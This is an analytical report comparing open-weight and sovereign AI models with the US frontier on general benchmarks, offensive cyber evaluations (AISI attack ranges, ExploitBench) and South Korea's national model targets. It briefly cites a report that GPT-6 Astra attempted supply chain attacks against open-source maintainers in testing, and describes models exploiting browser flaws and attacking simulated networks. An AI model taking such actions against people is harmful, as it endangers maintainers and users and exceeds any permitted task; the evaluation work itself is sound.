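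Moonshot AI published 35 test results for Kimi K3 in July. By scaling01's count, the model beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol, then a week old, on 19. But 24 of the tests cover vision or agentic tasks, very few cover mathematics, and none cover long documents. Using a broader set of tests, scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3 was four to five months behind.

The differences can come from the choice of tests and from familiarity with them, without any false reporting. CAISI got the same GPQA Diamond scores as the developers.

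*How far behind are open models* (2026), by the team behind the coding test WeirdML, tries to estimate how much familiarity with the tests matters. The team set score thresholds on 17 benchmarks, usually every 5 percentage points, and counted the months between the first closed model to pass each threshold and the first open-weight model to do so. From roughly 110 such intervals, they estimated that open-weight models currently lag by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Restricting the analysis to Chinese open-weight models hardly changed the recent results.

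The team suspects that developers fail to filter some benchmark material out of the training data, or tune their models to the tests. It says the private figure could also be too high, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, which may degrade them slightly, and because OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, made most of the judgements about which intervals to count, though the team overruled some of them. I would not rely on the difference between eight months and ten, but the difference between public and private tests is nearly a factor of two, large enough to remain after correcting for some of these problems.

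### Objections to the eight-month figure

A government deciding whether to buy American AI has good reason to ask whether CAISI is a neutral tester. The agency belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which promotes American AI, and President Trump's AI Action Plan requires the agency to evaluate Chinese frontier models. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, the announcement quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted."

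CAISI's main reply is that it committed to its list of tests before seeing the results. This stops it from dropping tests that Chinese models do well on, but not from favouring American strengths when it draws up the list. It has also published findings that do not suit the department's message. In May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest US equivalent, on five of seven tests, whereas in 2025 it had reported that a US model could match DeepSeek's best at 35 percent lower cost.

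Outsiders cannot check PortBench, because publishing it could let it into training data. They can also object to the harness. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its instructions, harness and token limits. A developer could fairly say that its model works better in the software it was trained with, but the same applies to the American models. A commenter on *How far behind are open models* noted that CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 figures for two American models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, were about six points below the official ones. CAISI averages the tasks differently.

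The WeirdML team, which has no known stake in US policy, found a gap of eight to ten months on private tests, and this is the best answer to the charge of bias. CAISI hosted the Chinese models itself, so poor outside hosting cannot explain its result.

It is much less certain whether the gap is growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* presented the May report as a sign that Chinese models were falling further behind. Two months later, CAISI's comparison for GLM-5.2 implied a lag of six months. But that comparison no longer included ARC-AGI-2, one of the tests with the widest gaps, so the apparent improvement may come partly from the change of tests.

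### Why another careful measure gives four months

Other estimates vary widely. In June 2026 Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* cited two of them. Stanford's AI Index suggested that Chinese models had largely erased the US lead, while David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, put that lead at six to nine months. The most systematic of the lower estimates comes from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In early 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed models on this index by an average of four months, or 8 points. A Mozilla report also put the gap at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

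Part of the difference from CAISI comes from the choice of tests. CAISI's May evaluation gave equal weight to five fields, and three of them (hacking, software and abstract reasoning) included a test with a wide gap. ECI has no fixed weights for fields. It uses a statistical fit to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. scaling01 lists the results available for Kimi K3, which came mostly from well-known benchmarks, including competition mathematics, science questions and chess puzzles. The WeirdML team's figures for public and private tests differ by about the same factor as Epoch AI's and CAISI's figures do.

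The other part is the conversion into months. Epoch AI describes its 8-point gap as similar to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5 when GPT-5.5 was the leading model. The two organizations therefore roughly agree on the difference in ability but disagree on how many months it represents.

For example, the estimated lag for Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI released in April 2026, depends on which US model it is compared with. It scored 151.6 on ECI, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). The lag is five months if counted from Gemini 3 Pro and more than eight if counted from GPT-5, and either starting point is defensible. scaling01 prefers to fit trend lines through each country's best models, which smooths out such jumps. This method gives a lag of about six months for Kimi K3, compared with four to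 five when counting back to the models with the closest scores.

The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Some of that error probably affects all models alike, so their order is more reliable than the interval suggests, but the index is still too imprecise to resolve a difference of two or three months. For a government that wants a model for unfamiliar software work, eight months is the safer figure to plan with, because it comes from tests that more closely resemble that work.

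All these lags measure how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. A country planning to catch up needs to know how long it will take to reach the frontier's current level. scaling01 projects that, if the trend continues, Chinese models will match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its release. That is about twice Kimi K3's backward-looking lag.

### Long tasks and the newest models

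METR's time horizons ought to be the best evidence on long agentic work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, to estimate a model's 50 percent horizon, the length of task it is expected to complete half the time.

The results for Chinese models are old. METR found that DeepSeek's models of mid-2025 were about as capable of autonomous work as frontier models from late 2024. Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 58 minutes, according to a commenter on *How far behind are open models*. This was roughly the level of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more than eight months older. GPT-5, which was three months older than Kimi, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so Kimi could manage tasks about 42 percent as long. Yet in CAISI's tests, Kimi slightly outscored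 GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics benchmarks.

METR's log of updates, which runs to May 2026, contains no later Chinese model. METR has limited capacity, and to test an open-weight model it must also find a host that runs the model correctly and keeps no record of METR's private tasks. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. If the leading model is beyond the range of the test, nobody can say what share of its time horizon a follower has reached. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

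The strongest evidence that the gap has since narrowed is Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that Moonshot AI launched in October 2026 and promised to release as open weights. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which includes several agentic tests. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all had 53. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes especially large gains in work that requires repeated coding, debugging and revision, where Chinese models had been weakest.

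But the same index had put Kimi K3 only about six weeks behind in July, when scaling01 calculated a gap of four to five months on ECI. The index gives heavy weight to agentic tasks and short programming problems and doesn't adjust for each test's difficulty. Kimi K3.1 Pro also needed 150 million output tokens to complete the index, against a median of 87 million for comparable models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The comparison predates the US models that lead in December.

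A PortBench score for Kimi K3.1 Pro would help show whether the improvement extends to unfamiliar software work. CAISI's next assessment after GLM-5.2, conducted with UK AISI in July, was of Kimi K3 and covered only cyber capability. On the evidence up to July, the gap outside cyber was hardest to close in difficult software tasks that developers could not have practised on, and whether that is still true is an open question.

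### Countries with fewer resources than China

CAISI's results do not explain why Chinese models fall behind on such tasks. Pukar Hamal, the head of the security company SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacks the most advanced chips and enough data. The WeirdML team suggests that large closed laboratories learn more from business customers who use their models for real work. If chips are the main cause, a country with fewer of them than China should expect a wider gap. If experience with customers matters more, public money for computing will not be enough for a country whose models have few users.

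Z.ai can raise far more money than its sales suggest. CAISI notes that the company had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, but investors valued it at about $65 billion in July 2026. Its low revenue therefore doesn't show that a mid-sized national developer could do as well.

Mistral Medium 3, a French model from May 2025, scored 134.2 on an earlier version of Epoch AI's index, 10 points below OpenAI's o3, which had come out three weeks before. It was about level with o1-preview, then eight months old. The best open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of only three months and 7 points on that version of the index. Mistral's score is a single observation from outside the two leading countries, and a general index doesn't show how far the model was behind on long software tasks. To measure that gap for its own model, a country would need to test it and the US models on a held-out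 test like PortBench, with the same harness and token budget.

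## Independent tests of cyber capability

AISI, CAISI and Epoch AI have each measured how far the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, trail the leading American models at hacking. The Chinese models are again included as comparisons, not as sovereign models. The testers used short security puzzles, exploit development tasks and cyber ranges.

### Puzzles, exploits and simulated networks

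A capture-the-flag challenge is a security puzzle in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed system and retrieves a hidden piece of text. In July 2026 AISI compared models on 70 short tasks of this general kind. Eighteen suit a person with technical training but little knowledge of security, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years of experience, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task. Such tasks are easy to mark, but they test one skill at a time, and most are now too easy for the best models. No model could complete an expert-level puzzle before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 percent of the time.

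An exploit is code that turns a software flaw into control over the program that contains it. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far a model can get towards a working exploit. It uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. Google has already repaired all 41 and the model receives the repair, so the benchmark does not measure skill at finding unknown flaws. Software checks which of 16 levels the model has achieved, from reaching the faulty code to taking full control. The top level is hard for people too, and Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any of these flaws.

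In May 2026 Lee and Brumley found that eight publicly available models could routinely reach the faulty code and trigger a crash, but could almost never take control. GPT-5.5 took full control on only one flaw, and only when it ran in its developer's own software. Mythos Preview, a restricted model, did so on 18 of the 41 flaws tested. A government that compared its own model only with publicly available ones would have missed nearly all of this ability.

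A cyber range is a simulated network that a model must attack from beginning to end. The best known is AISI's The Last Ones, the 32-step attack described earlier, in which the model tries to take data from a protected database on a network of about 20 machines. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the steps fall into nine milestones, so a failed run still shows how far the model got. A run can use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit for one of AISI's short tasks. The harness condenses the record of earlier work so the model can keep going.

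### Results up to July 2026

In late 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking on two sets of security tasks. Kimi scored 40.0 on Cybench and 50.5 on CVE-Bench, while GPT-5 scored 73.5 and 65.6. Claude Opus 4, about half a year older than the Kimi model, also beat it on both. This suggests a lag of around six months or more, in line with the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

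In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. By May AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Ho's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* puts Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws about seven months ahead of the earlier trend.

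In July, AISI published an estimate that open-weight models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months, less than in 2025. Both figures come from GLM-5.2, which was four months behind on short tasks, at all four levels of difficulty, and seven months behind on The Last Ones, the range described earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that AISI does not count as part of the cyber frontier. DeepSeek's lag on long attacks was therefore more than seven months, so the 4-to-7-month estimate describes only the best open-weight model of the time.

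AISI could not tell why the Chinese models stalled. They may have lacked the security skill for a particular step or been unable to sustain a long plan. A country trying to improve its own model would need to know which, because more training on security problems would help with a lack of skill but might do little for long-term planning.

The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a full-length range attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On tasks that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. A cheaper model can make more attempts for the same money, which partly compensates for lower reliability, but only on tasks it sometimes completes.

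Later in July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a week after its release. It averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, well ahead of GLM-5.2's 11 but behind the 28.5 averaged by the most capable US models. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the model scored 32.2 percent overall on ExploitBench, while the leading US models, which the agencies did not name, averaged 76.2 percent.

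That gives a score ratio of 42 percent, which overstates how close Kimi K3 comes to the US models because the overall score includes credit for the easier levels. Kimi K3 took full control on none of the 41 flaws, while the US models did so on an average of 20. If the 41 flaws are a fair sample, its true success rate is probably below about 7 percent. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as one possible explanation for the large gap between Kimi K3's general and cyber scores.

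### Results from the autumn

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index. It scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported the finding on 23 October, a day before Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the estimate does not include that model.

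In early 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months on its general index. Its cyber estimate comes from a different time of year but uses related methods, and the two together suggest that open-weight models are two or three months further behind in cyber capability than in general ability. Comparing figures from different organisations would give another impression, because AISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro five months behind on short cyber tasks, while CAISI put the same model eight months behind overall.

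By the summer, the cyber range The Last Ones had become too easy to separate the leading models. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months* describes AISI results in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the range on average. AISI therefore built harder ranges. The first, Doing Life, is a small company network with basic protections such as antivirus software on every machine, and Doing Life Advanced is a harder version of it. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, the hardest range.

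On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the Chinese model matched Mythos 5, an American model from June, on these three networks. No open-weight model had reached that level before. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed Doing Life in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. On the advanced version, Kimi succeeded once, while Mythos 5 came close but never finished. Neither model completed Zero Energy.

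A week earlier, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had reported that two OpenAI models completed that range in every finished run. By Constantin's account, GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra had a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

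The success came with some help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and that AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards. Even so, Zero Energy is a better test than The Last Ones in one important respect. AISI had planted a route through The Last Ones, whereas in Zero Energy the models had to find routes that nobody had planted.

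### A steady lag while capability rises

AISI says that open-weight models' lag behind the frontier has "broadly held" since July. Over that period, open-weight models went from stalling a third of the way through a weakly defended network to sometimes completing an attack on a better protected one, but frontier models improved too.

The table below pairs Chinese open-weight models with American models that reached about the same level earlier. Dates are release dates, except Mythos Preview's, which is its announcement date.

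| Level | US model | Chinese open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, about 11 steps on average | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 7 months |
| AISI's short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| The Last Ones, 16 or 17 steps on average | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 5 months |
| The Last Ones, first full completion | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 3 months |
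| Doing Life, 2 or 3 completions in 10 | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | 4 months |
| Zero Energy, full completion | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | None reported by early December | Unknown |

The three-month figure understates Kimi K3's lag, because K3 finished one attempt in ten, compared with three in ten for Mythos Preview. Moonshot AI also didn't publish the weights of K3.1 Pro until November, so nobody could run the model independently until about five months after Mythos 5 came out. Allowing for both points, the gaps in the table are consistent with AISI's range of 4 to 7 months and show no clear trend.

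The same lag in months can produce very different gaps in scores, depending on how much the leading models improved in that time. When the Chinese model Kimi K3 came out, it did slightly better on The Last Ones than Opus 4.6 had five months earlier. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had come out during those five months, so Kimi K3 looked far behind. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra, from September, succeeded in every completed one. A country two months behind OpenAI could therefore have scored zero on this test when OpenAI's newest model scored 100 percent.

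Other tests also show a large improvement over those two months. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same two models on CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to carry out a full attack and recover from its own failures. The average success rate rose from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 percent for GPT-6 Astra. On the company's FrontierCyber test, which uses real software and hardware, success rose from 14 to 63 percent on tasks labelled easy and from 17 to 39 percent on those labelled hard. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard tasks than on the easy ones, so the labels are a poor guide to difficulty for AI models, and the direction of the improvement at each level is more informative than its size. Neither model solved any task in the top category.

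ExploitBench went from difficult to saturated within months. In May, the best model took full control on 18 of the 41 flaws. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score by September. Open-weight models were improving too. Jaeho Lee found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could produce working exploits for six Firefox releases, though this was a different task from the one Kimi K3 had failed completely.

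AISI estimates that frontier models' cyber capability has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, measured on tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. Its earlier estimate was eight months. Leaving out any one model changes the new figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Other groups' data show similar rates. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks. Lyptus Research, which worked with ten professional security experts, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 and 9.8 months since 2019, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

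Suppose the leader can complete one-hour tasks, task length doubles every 4.7 months, and a follower stays exactly six months behind. The follower can then complete tasks of about 25 minutes. A year later, the leader can complete tasks of almost six hours and the follower tasks of almost two and a half. The follower can now complete much longer tasks than the leader could at the start, and the ratio between their task lengths is unchanged, but the absolute difference has grown from 35 minutes to about three and a half hours.

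The doubling time is less certain than these calculations suggest. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six of the tasks take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even under the 2.5-million-token limit. AISI could therefore tell that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had moved above the trend, but not how far above it they were or whether a faster trend had begun. If progress comes in jumps, a smooth curve will also give a poor estimate of how far behind a follower is in any particular month.

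If open-weight models remain 4 to 7 months behind, one of them should match GPT-6 Astra's September level roughly between January and April 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in an assessment that Martin quotes, expects open-weight models to reach today's closed frontier sometime in 2027. The January-to-April estimate assumes that open-weight models can catch up after a jump as quickly as they have during gradual progress. AISI warned in July that its results could not predict whether they would. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the first good evidence that they can, since it matched a model released after the April jump.

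### Undefended networks and small samples

None of AISI's ranges has a security team trying to stop the attack. Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* reports that the newest ranges also lack cloud services and penalties for setting off alarms. AISI says the December results do not necessarily show that either model could compromise a well-defended network.

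The lack of active defenders in the simulation affects estimates of the gap between models as well as of the danger they pose. In the simulation, a model can fail at one step a hundred times and lose only tokens. On a real network that people are monitoring, each failed attempt might expose it. A less reliable model fails more often, so active defence would probably hinder the trailing model more than the leading one, and the ranges may understate the gap. No published result tests this directly.

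Another weakness is the small number of networks. Ten runs on The Last Ones show how reliably a model attacks that network, but little about how it would do on others. AISI called its range comparison weaker evidence than its short tasks for this reason. Until spring 2026 it had reported on only two ranges, and two of the three newer ones are versions of Doing Life.

The December result also rests on few attempts. With 3 successes in 10, the true success rate could be between about 7 and 65 percent, and with 2 in 10, between about 3 and 56 percent. Kimi K3.1 Pro might therefore be considerably better or worse than Mythos 5 at attacking Doing Life, although its extra success on the advanced version makes a large deficit less likely. The Zero Energy result is much firmer, because 12 successes in 12 attempts imply a true success rate above about 73 percent on that network with the head start.

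### Whether the tests underrate open models

The most common objection to these comparisons is that the testing did not draw out the full capability of the open-weight models. UK AISI acknowledges that this probably lowered those models' July scores slightly. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, UK AISI and CAISI could also run only some of their tests on it. They therefore estimated its overall cyber capability from ExploitBench alone, and the estimate has a wider margin of error than those for other models.

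The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that a harness, the software around a model, removed the differences between models in an index of AI cyber threats from Booz Allen, an American consultancy. The article treats part of the company's report as a sales pitch, so the result needs confirmation. If it holds, a country with a weaker model could gain a lot from investing in its harness. The owner of a stronger model could use the same harness, though, so the differences might reappear on harder tasks.

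Several results count against under-elicitation as the main explanation. Lee and Brumley gave models targeted feedback during ExploitBench tasks and also ran them in their developers' own software. Both could save time and money, but neither seemed to remove the main barrier to higher levels. However, they tested publicly available models in general and did not include Kimi K3. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AISI ran both models in the same agent setup in December. The open-weight model did as well as its American counterpart, so AISI's way of testing does not always hold open models back.

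A more specific version of the same complaint is that a model that thinks at great length may run out of tokens before it finishes a task, and Moonshot AI's models use a lot of tokens. On the short tasks, the token limit seems to have made no difference to the estimated lag. When AISI repeated the comparison on a larger set of 96 tasks, with 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million, the open-weight models still matched the same American models.

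On the ranges, whether a larger token budget would help depends on the model. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of The Last Ones with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, then stalled around step 11, so more tokens would probably not have helped it much. Kimi K3 may have had more to gain. But American models were also still improving when they reached the 100-million-token limit, and recent models gain disproportionately from larger budgets. Raising the limit could therefore widen the gap as easily as close it.

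Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench avoids much of this problem by limiting the number of turns to 300, where a turn is one round of thinking followed by one use of a tool. A model that writes more in each turn does not reach the limit sooner. Kimi K3's failure to take control of any target is therefore harder to blame on a token limit than its results on the range are.

The tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro may also understate what its developer could build. *Kimi K3.1 Pro: Near the Frontier* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot AI measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. The released model nevertheless refused none of AISI's tasks and matched Mythos 5. It might have done better without the reduction, so four months may overestimate Moonshot AI's lag, unless the American companies' unreleased models are also counted.

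### Countries outside the US and China

All the models named in these AISI, CAISI and Epoch AI results are American or Chinese. The results include no scores for Korean, French, Canadian, Indian or Emirati models on The Last Ones, ExploitBench or the newer ranges. They therefore cannot support a government's claim that its sovereign model from this group is close to the frontier in cybersecurity, or show precisely how far behind it is.

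AISI found that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading US models. For the reasons given earlier, a developer that trains from scratch with less computing power than Moonshot AI or Z.ai would probably be at least that far behind. If it trailed the Chinese leaders by as much as they trail the Americans, its total lag would be 8 to 14 months. In December 2026, its models would then be somewhere between the level of Sonnet 4.5 and that of Mythos Preview, a range that includes the April jump. They might be unable to finish The Last Ones at all, or they might finish a few attempts in ten.

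Scores on general tests are a poor substitute for cyber tests. scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was four to five months behind on Epoch AI's general index, yet the model failed to take full control using any ExploitBench flaw. A sovereign model with a similar general score could do better or worse on cyber tests, depending on how much security work its training included. Epoch's index would not show this difference because it mostly covers mathematics, science and ordinary programming.

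A country could test its own model fairly cheaply because Lee and Brumley have published ExploitBench's code and test environments. A ministry or university can run the benchmark and compare the result with Kimi K3's 32 percent and GLM-5.2's 24 percent. Because the benchmark is public, a high score would need confirmation on unpublished tasks. AISI's ranges would provide such tasks, but an outside government would need the institute's cooperation to use them.

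The test should also match the model's level. Zero Energy would be nearly useless for most sovereign models today, because a score of zero doesn't show whether a model is five months or two years behind. AISI's short tasks, which have four difficulty levels, or the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones would measure a weaker model's ability much more precisely.

Until such results exist, the best public point of comparison for a sovereign cyber model may be a free Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. A government willing to run it on its own machines can roughly match the June 2026 frontier on AISI's newer ranges without training anything. A domestic model that does worse may still be worth having because the government would control it and could trust how it was made, but its hacking ability would not justify it.

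## South Korea's 95 percent target and its results

South Korea's science ministry launched its national AI foundation model project in June 2025, aiming for at least 95 percent of the performance of the leading global models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other developers can adapt to particular uses. In August 2026 the ministry announced results for the four teams then competing. The best team's model reached about 75 percent of the leading global model's score on the main index, and the ministry eliminated the company that had built it.

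### The target and the first round

The ministry supplies chips and data to the competing teams, evaluates them in three stages and drops the weakest until two are left. It plans to support those two until the end of 2027. *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026) specifies the target as at least 95 percent of the performance of the latest global models from the past six months.

That wording does not make clear which model to compare with. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) put Claude Fable 5 at 60 points on its Intelligence Index, Claude Opus 4.8 at 56 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro at 44. All three were less than six months old. Meeting a 95 percent target would take 57 points against Fable 5, 53 against Opus 4.8 and 42 against DeepSeek V4 Pro. Fable 5 was also unavailable at the time, so it was unclear whether it counted.

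Five teams entered. In January 2026 the ministry dropped the team led by NC AI, and it dropped Naver Cloud's team over the rule on training from scratch. LG AI Research did best in that round. The Korea Times' *LG's K-EXAONE delivers top benchmark results* reports that K-EXAONE came first on 10 of 13 tests and scored 32 on the Artificial Analysis index. The American model GPT-5.2 led the index that month with 51, so K-EXAONE reached 63 percent of the top score. LG said it had used only about half of its available training data and expected to improve the model a good deal.

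The ministry then held an extra selection round to fill a vacant place and chose Motif Technologies, a startup with a small research staff. Critics saw the extra round as a change of the rules.

### The August scores

In the second round, benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, expert assessments for 35 and user evaluations for 25. The Artificial Analysis index supplied 25 of the 40 benchmark points. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) gives the index scores of all four teams. Money Today's *Second round of the extended match* gives the scores of the leading models as 63 for Claude Opus 5, 62 for Fable 5 and 61 for GPT-5.6.

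| Team and model | Index score | Share of the leader's 63 | Points short of 95 percent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif Technologies, Motif 3 | 47 | 75% | 13 | Eliminated |
| Upstage, Solar Open2 | 37 | 59% | 23 | Advanced |
| SK Telecom, A.X K2 | 35 | 56% | 25 | Advanced |
| LG AI Research, K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | 49% | 29 | Advanced |

According to Money Today, the ministry said that the target would have required a score above 57. That is about three points too low for the leader it named, since 95 percent of 63 is almost 60. A threshold of 57 would be right for Fable 5's June score of 60, or for GPT-5.6's 61 if the ministry rounded down. The difference does not change the result for any of the teams. However, the leading score had risen by three points in two months, which raised the target from 57 to about 60.

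The scores also give a rough minimum for the lag. CAISI was already testing GPT-5.5 in April, and the model had 55 points on the index in June. Motif 3 scored eight points lower in mid-August, so it was at least three and a half months behind the frontier on this index. The three surviving models were further behind.

When announcing the results, Ryu Je-myung, the second vice science minister, said the gap with the world's top models had narrowed since the first round. The published figures support this for Motif, which reached 75 percent, compared with K-EXAONE's 63 percent in January. They don't clearly support it for the surviving teams, the best of which reached 59 percent. But the comparison is unfair to those teams because Artificial Analysis made the index harder in June, and K-EXAONE would probably have scored below 32 on the August version.

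The ratios also leave out some evidence of progress. According to DigitalToday (2026), Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, told reporters that the company's first Solar Open model could proofread, answer questions and search but could not use tools as an agent. He said its successor could use tools this way.

### Updating the figure

In the August results, Motif scored 47, which is 75 percent of the 63 scored by Opus 5, the best model at the time. Those results came from version 4.1.1 of the index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced on 6 August, so dividing Motif's 47 by the newest top score would not show where South Korea stands against today's leaders.

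Version 4.2 replaced the August version on 4 September. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 led the new version and that GPT-6 Astra came second, four points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. With the same lead over Sol on the August version, GPT-6 Astra would have scored about 65. Within a month of the results, Motif 3's ratio would have fallen to 72 percent and the 95 percent threshold risen to nearly 62. This is only an estimate, because the two versions contain different tests.

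The version now in use, 5.0.1, is too different even for that. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine evaluations, each either new since August or a revised form of an older test. Scores are now much lower. Fable 5 had 62 in August, while its successor, Fable 5.1, had 53 in October, when Opus 5.5 led with 58. Dividing Motif's August score by the two October scores would give 89 and 81 percent, which would make South Korea seem to have made great progress even though its model had not changed.

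Updating the figure reliably requires running Motif 3 and the December leaders on the same version. The ministry will face this problem in February 2027, when it evaluates the three remaining teams. Unless it also retests the August models, it will not be able to tell reliably whether the gap has narrowed.

### Why Upstage went from 44.4 to 37

On 16 June Upstage announced that a preview of Solar Open2 had scored 44.4 on the Artificial Analysis index. Two months later the ministry reported 37 for Solar Open2. The difference is more likely due to a change in the index than to exaggeration by the company. Upstage's figure was for version 4.0, and the company said that Artificial Analysis had measured it independently. Artificial Analysis published version 4.1 on the day of the announcement.

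The new version gave more weight to agentic work and replaced several tests that the best models had nearly mastered. One of these was τ²-Bench Telecom, in which an agent deals with simulated customers of a phone company. Upstage reported that its preview scored 98 percent on it, compared with 98.5 for Fable 5 and 96.2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Upstage had therefore easily exceeded the government's target on that test. Artificial Analysis replaced it with a banking version with harder, more realistic cases. It also removed another test, IFBench, because the leading models had all become too good at it.

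The banking test has a weight of 14 percent. If the old test had about the same weight, the fall from 98 percent to 45 percent would account for the entire 7.4-point loss. Part of the loss may have other causes. The preview and the final model could differ, and the other replacements probably lowered the score too. The August update is unlikely to be responsible, because it moved most models by less than a point and generally upwards.

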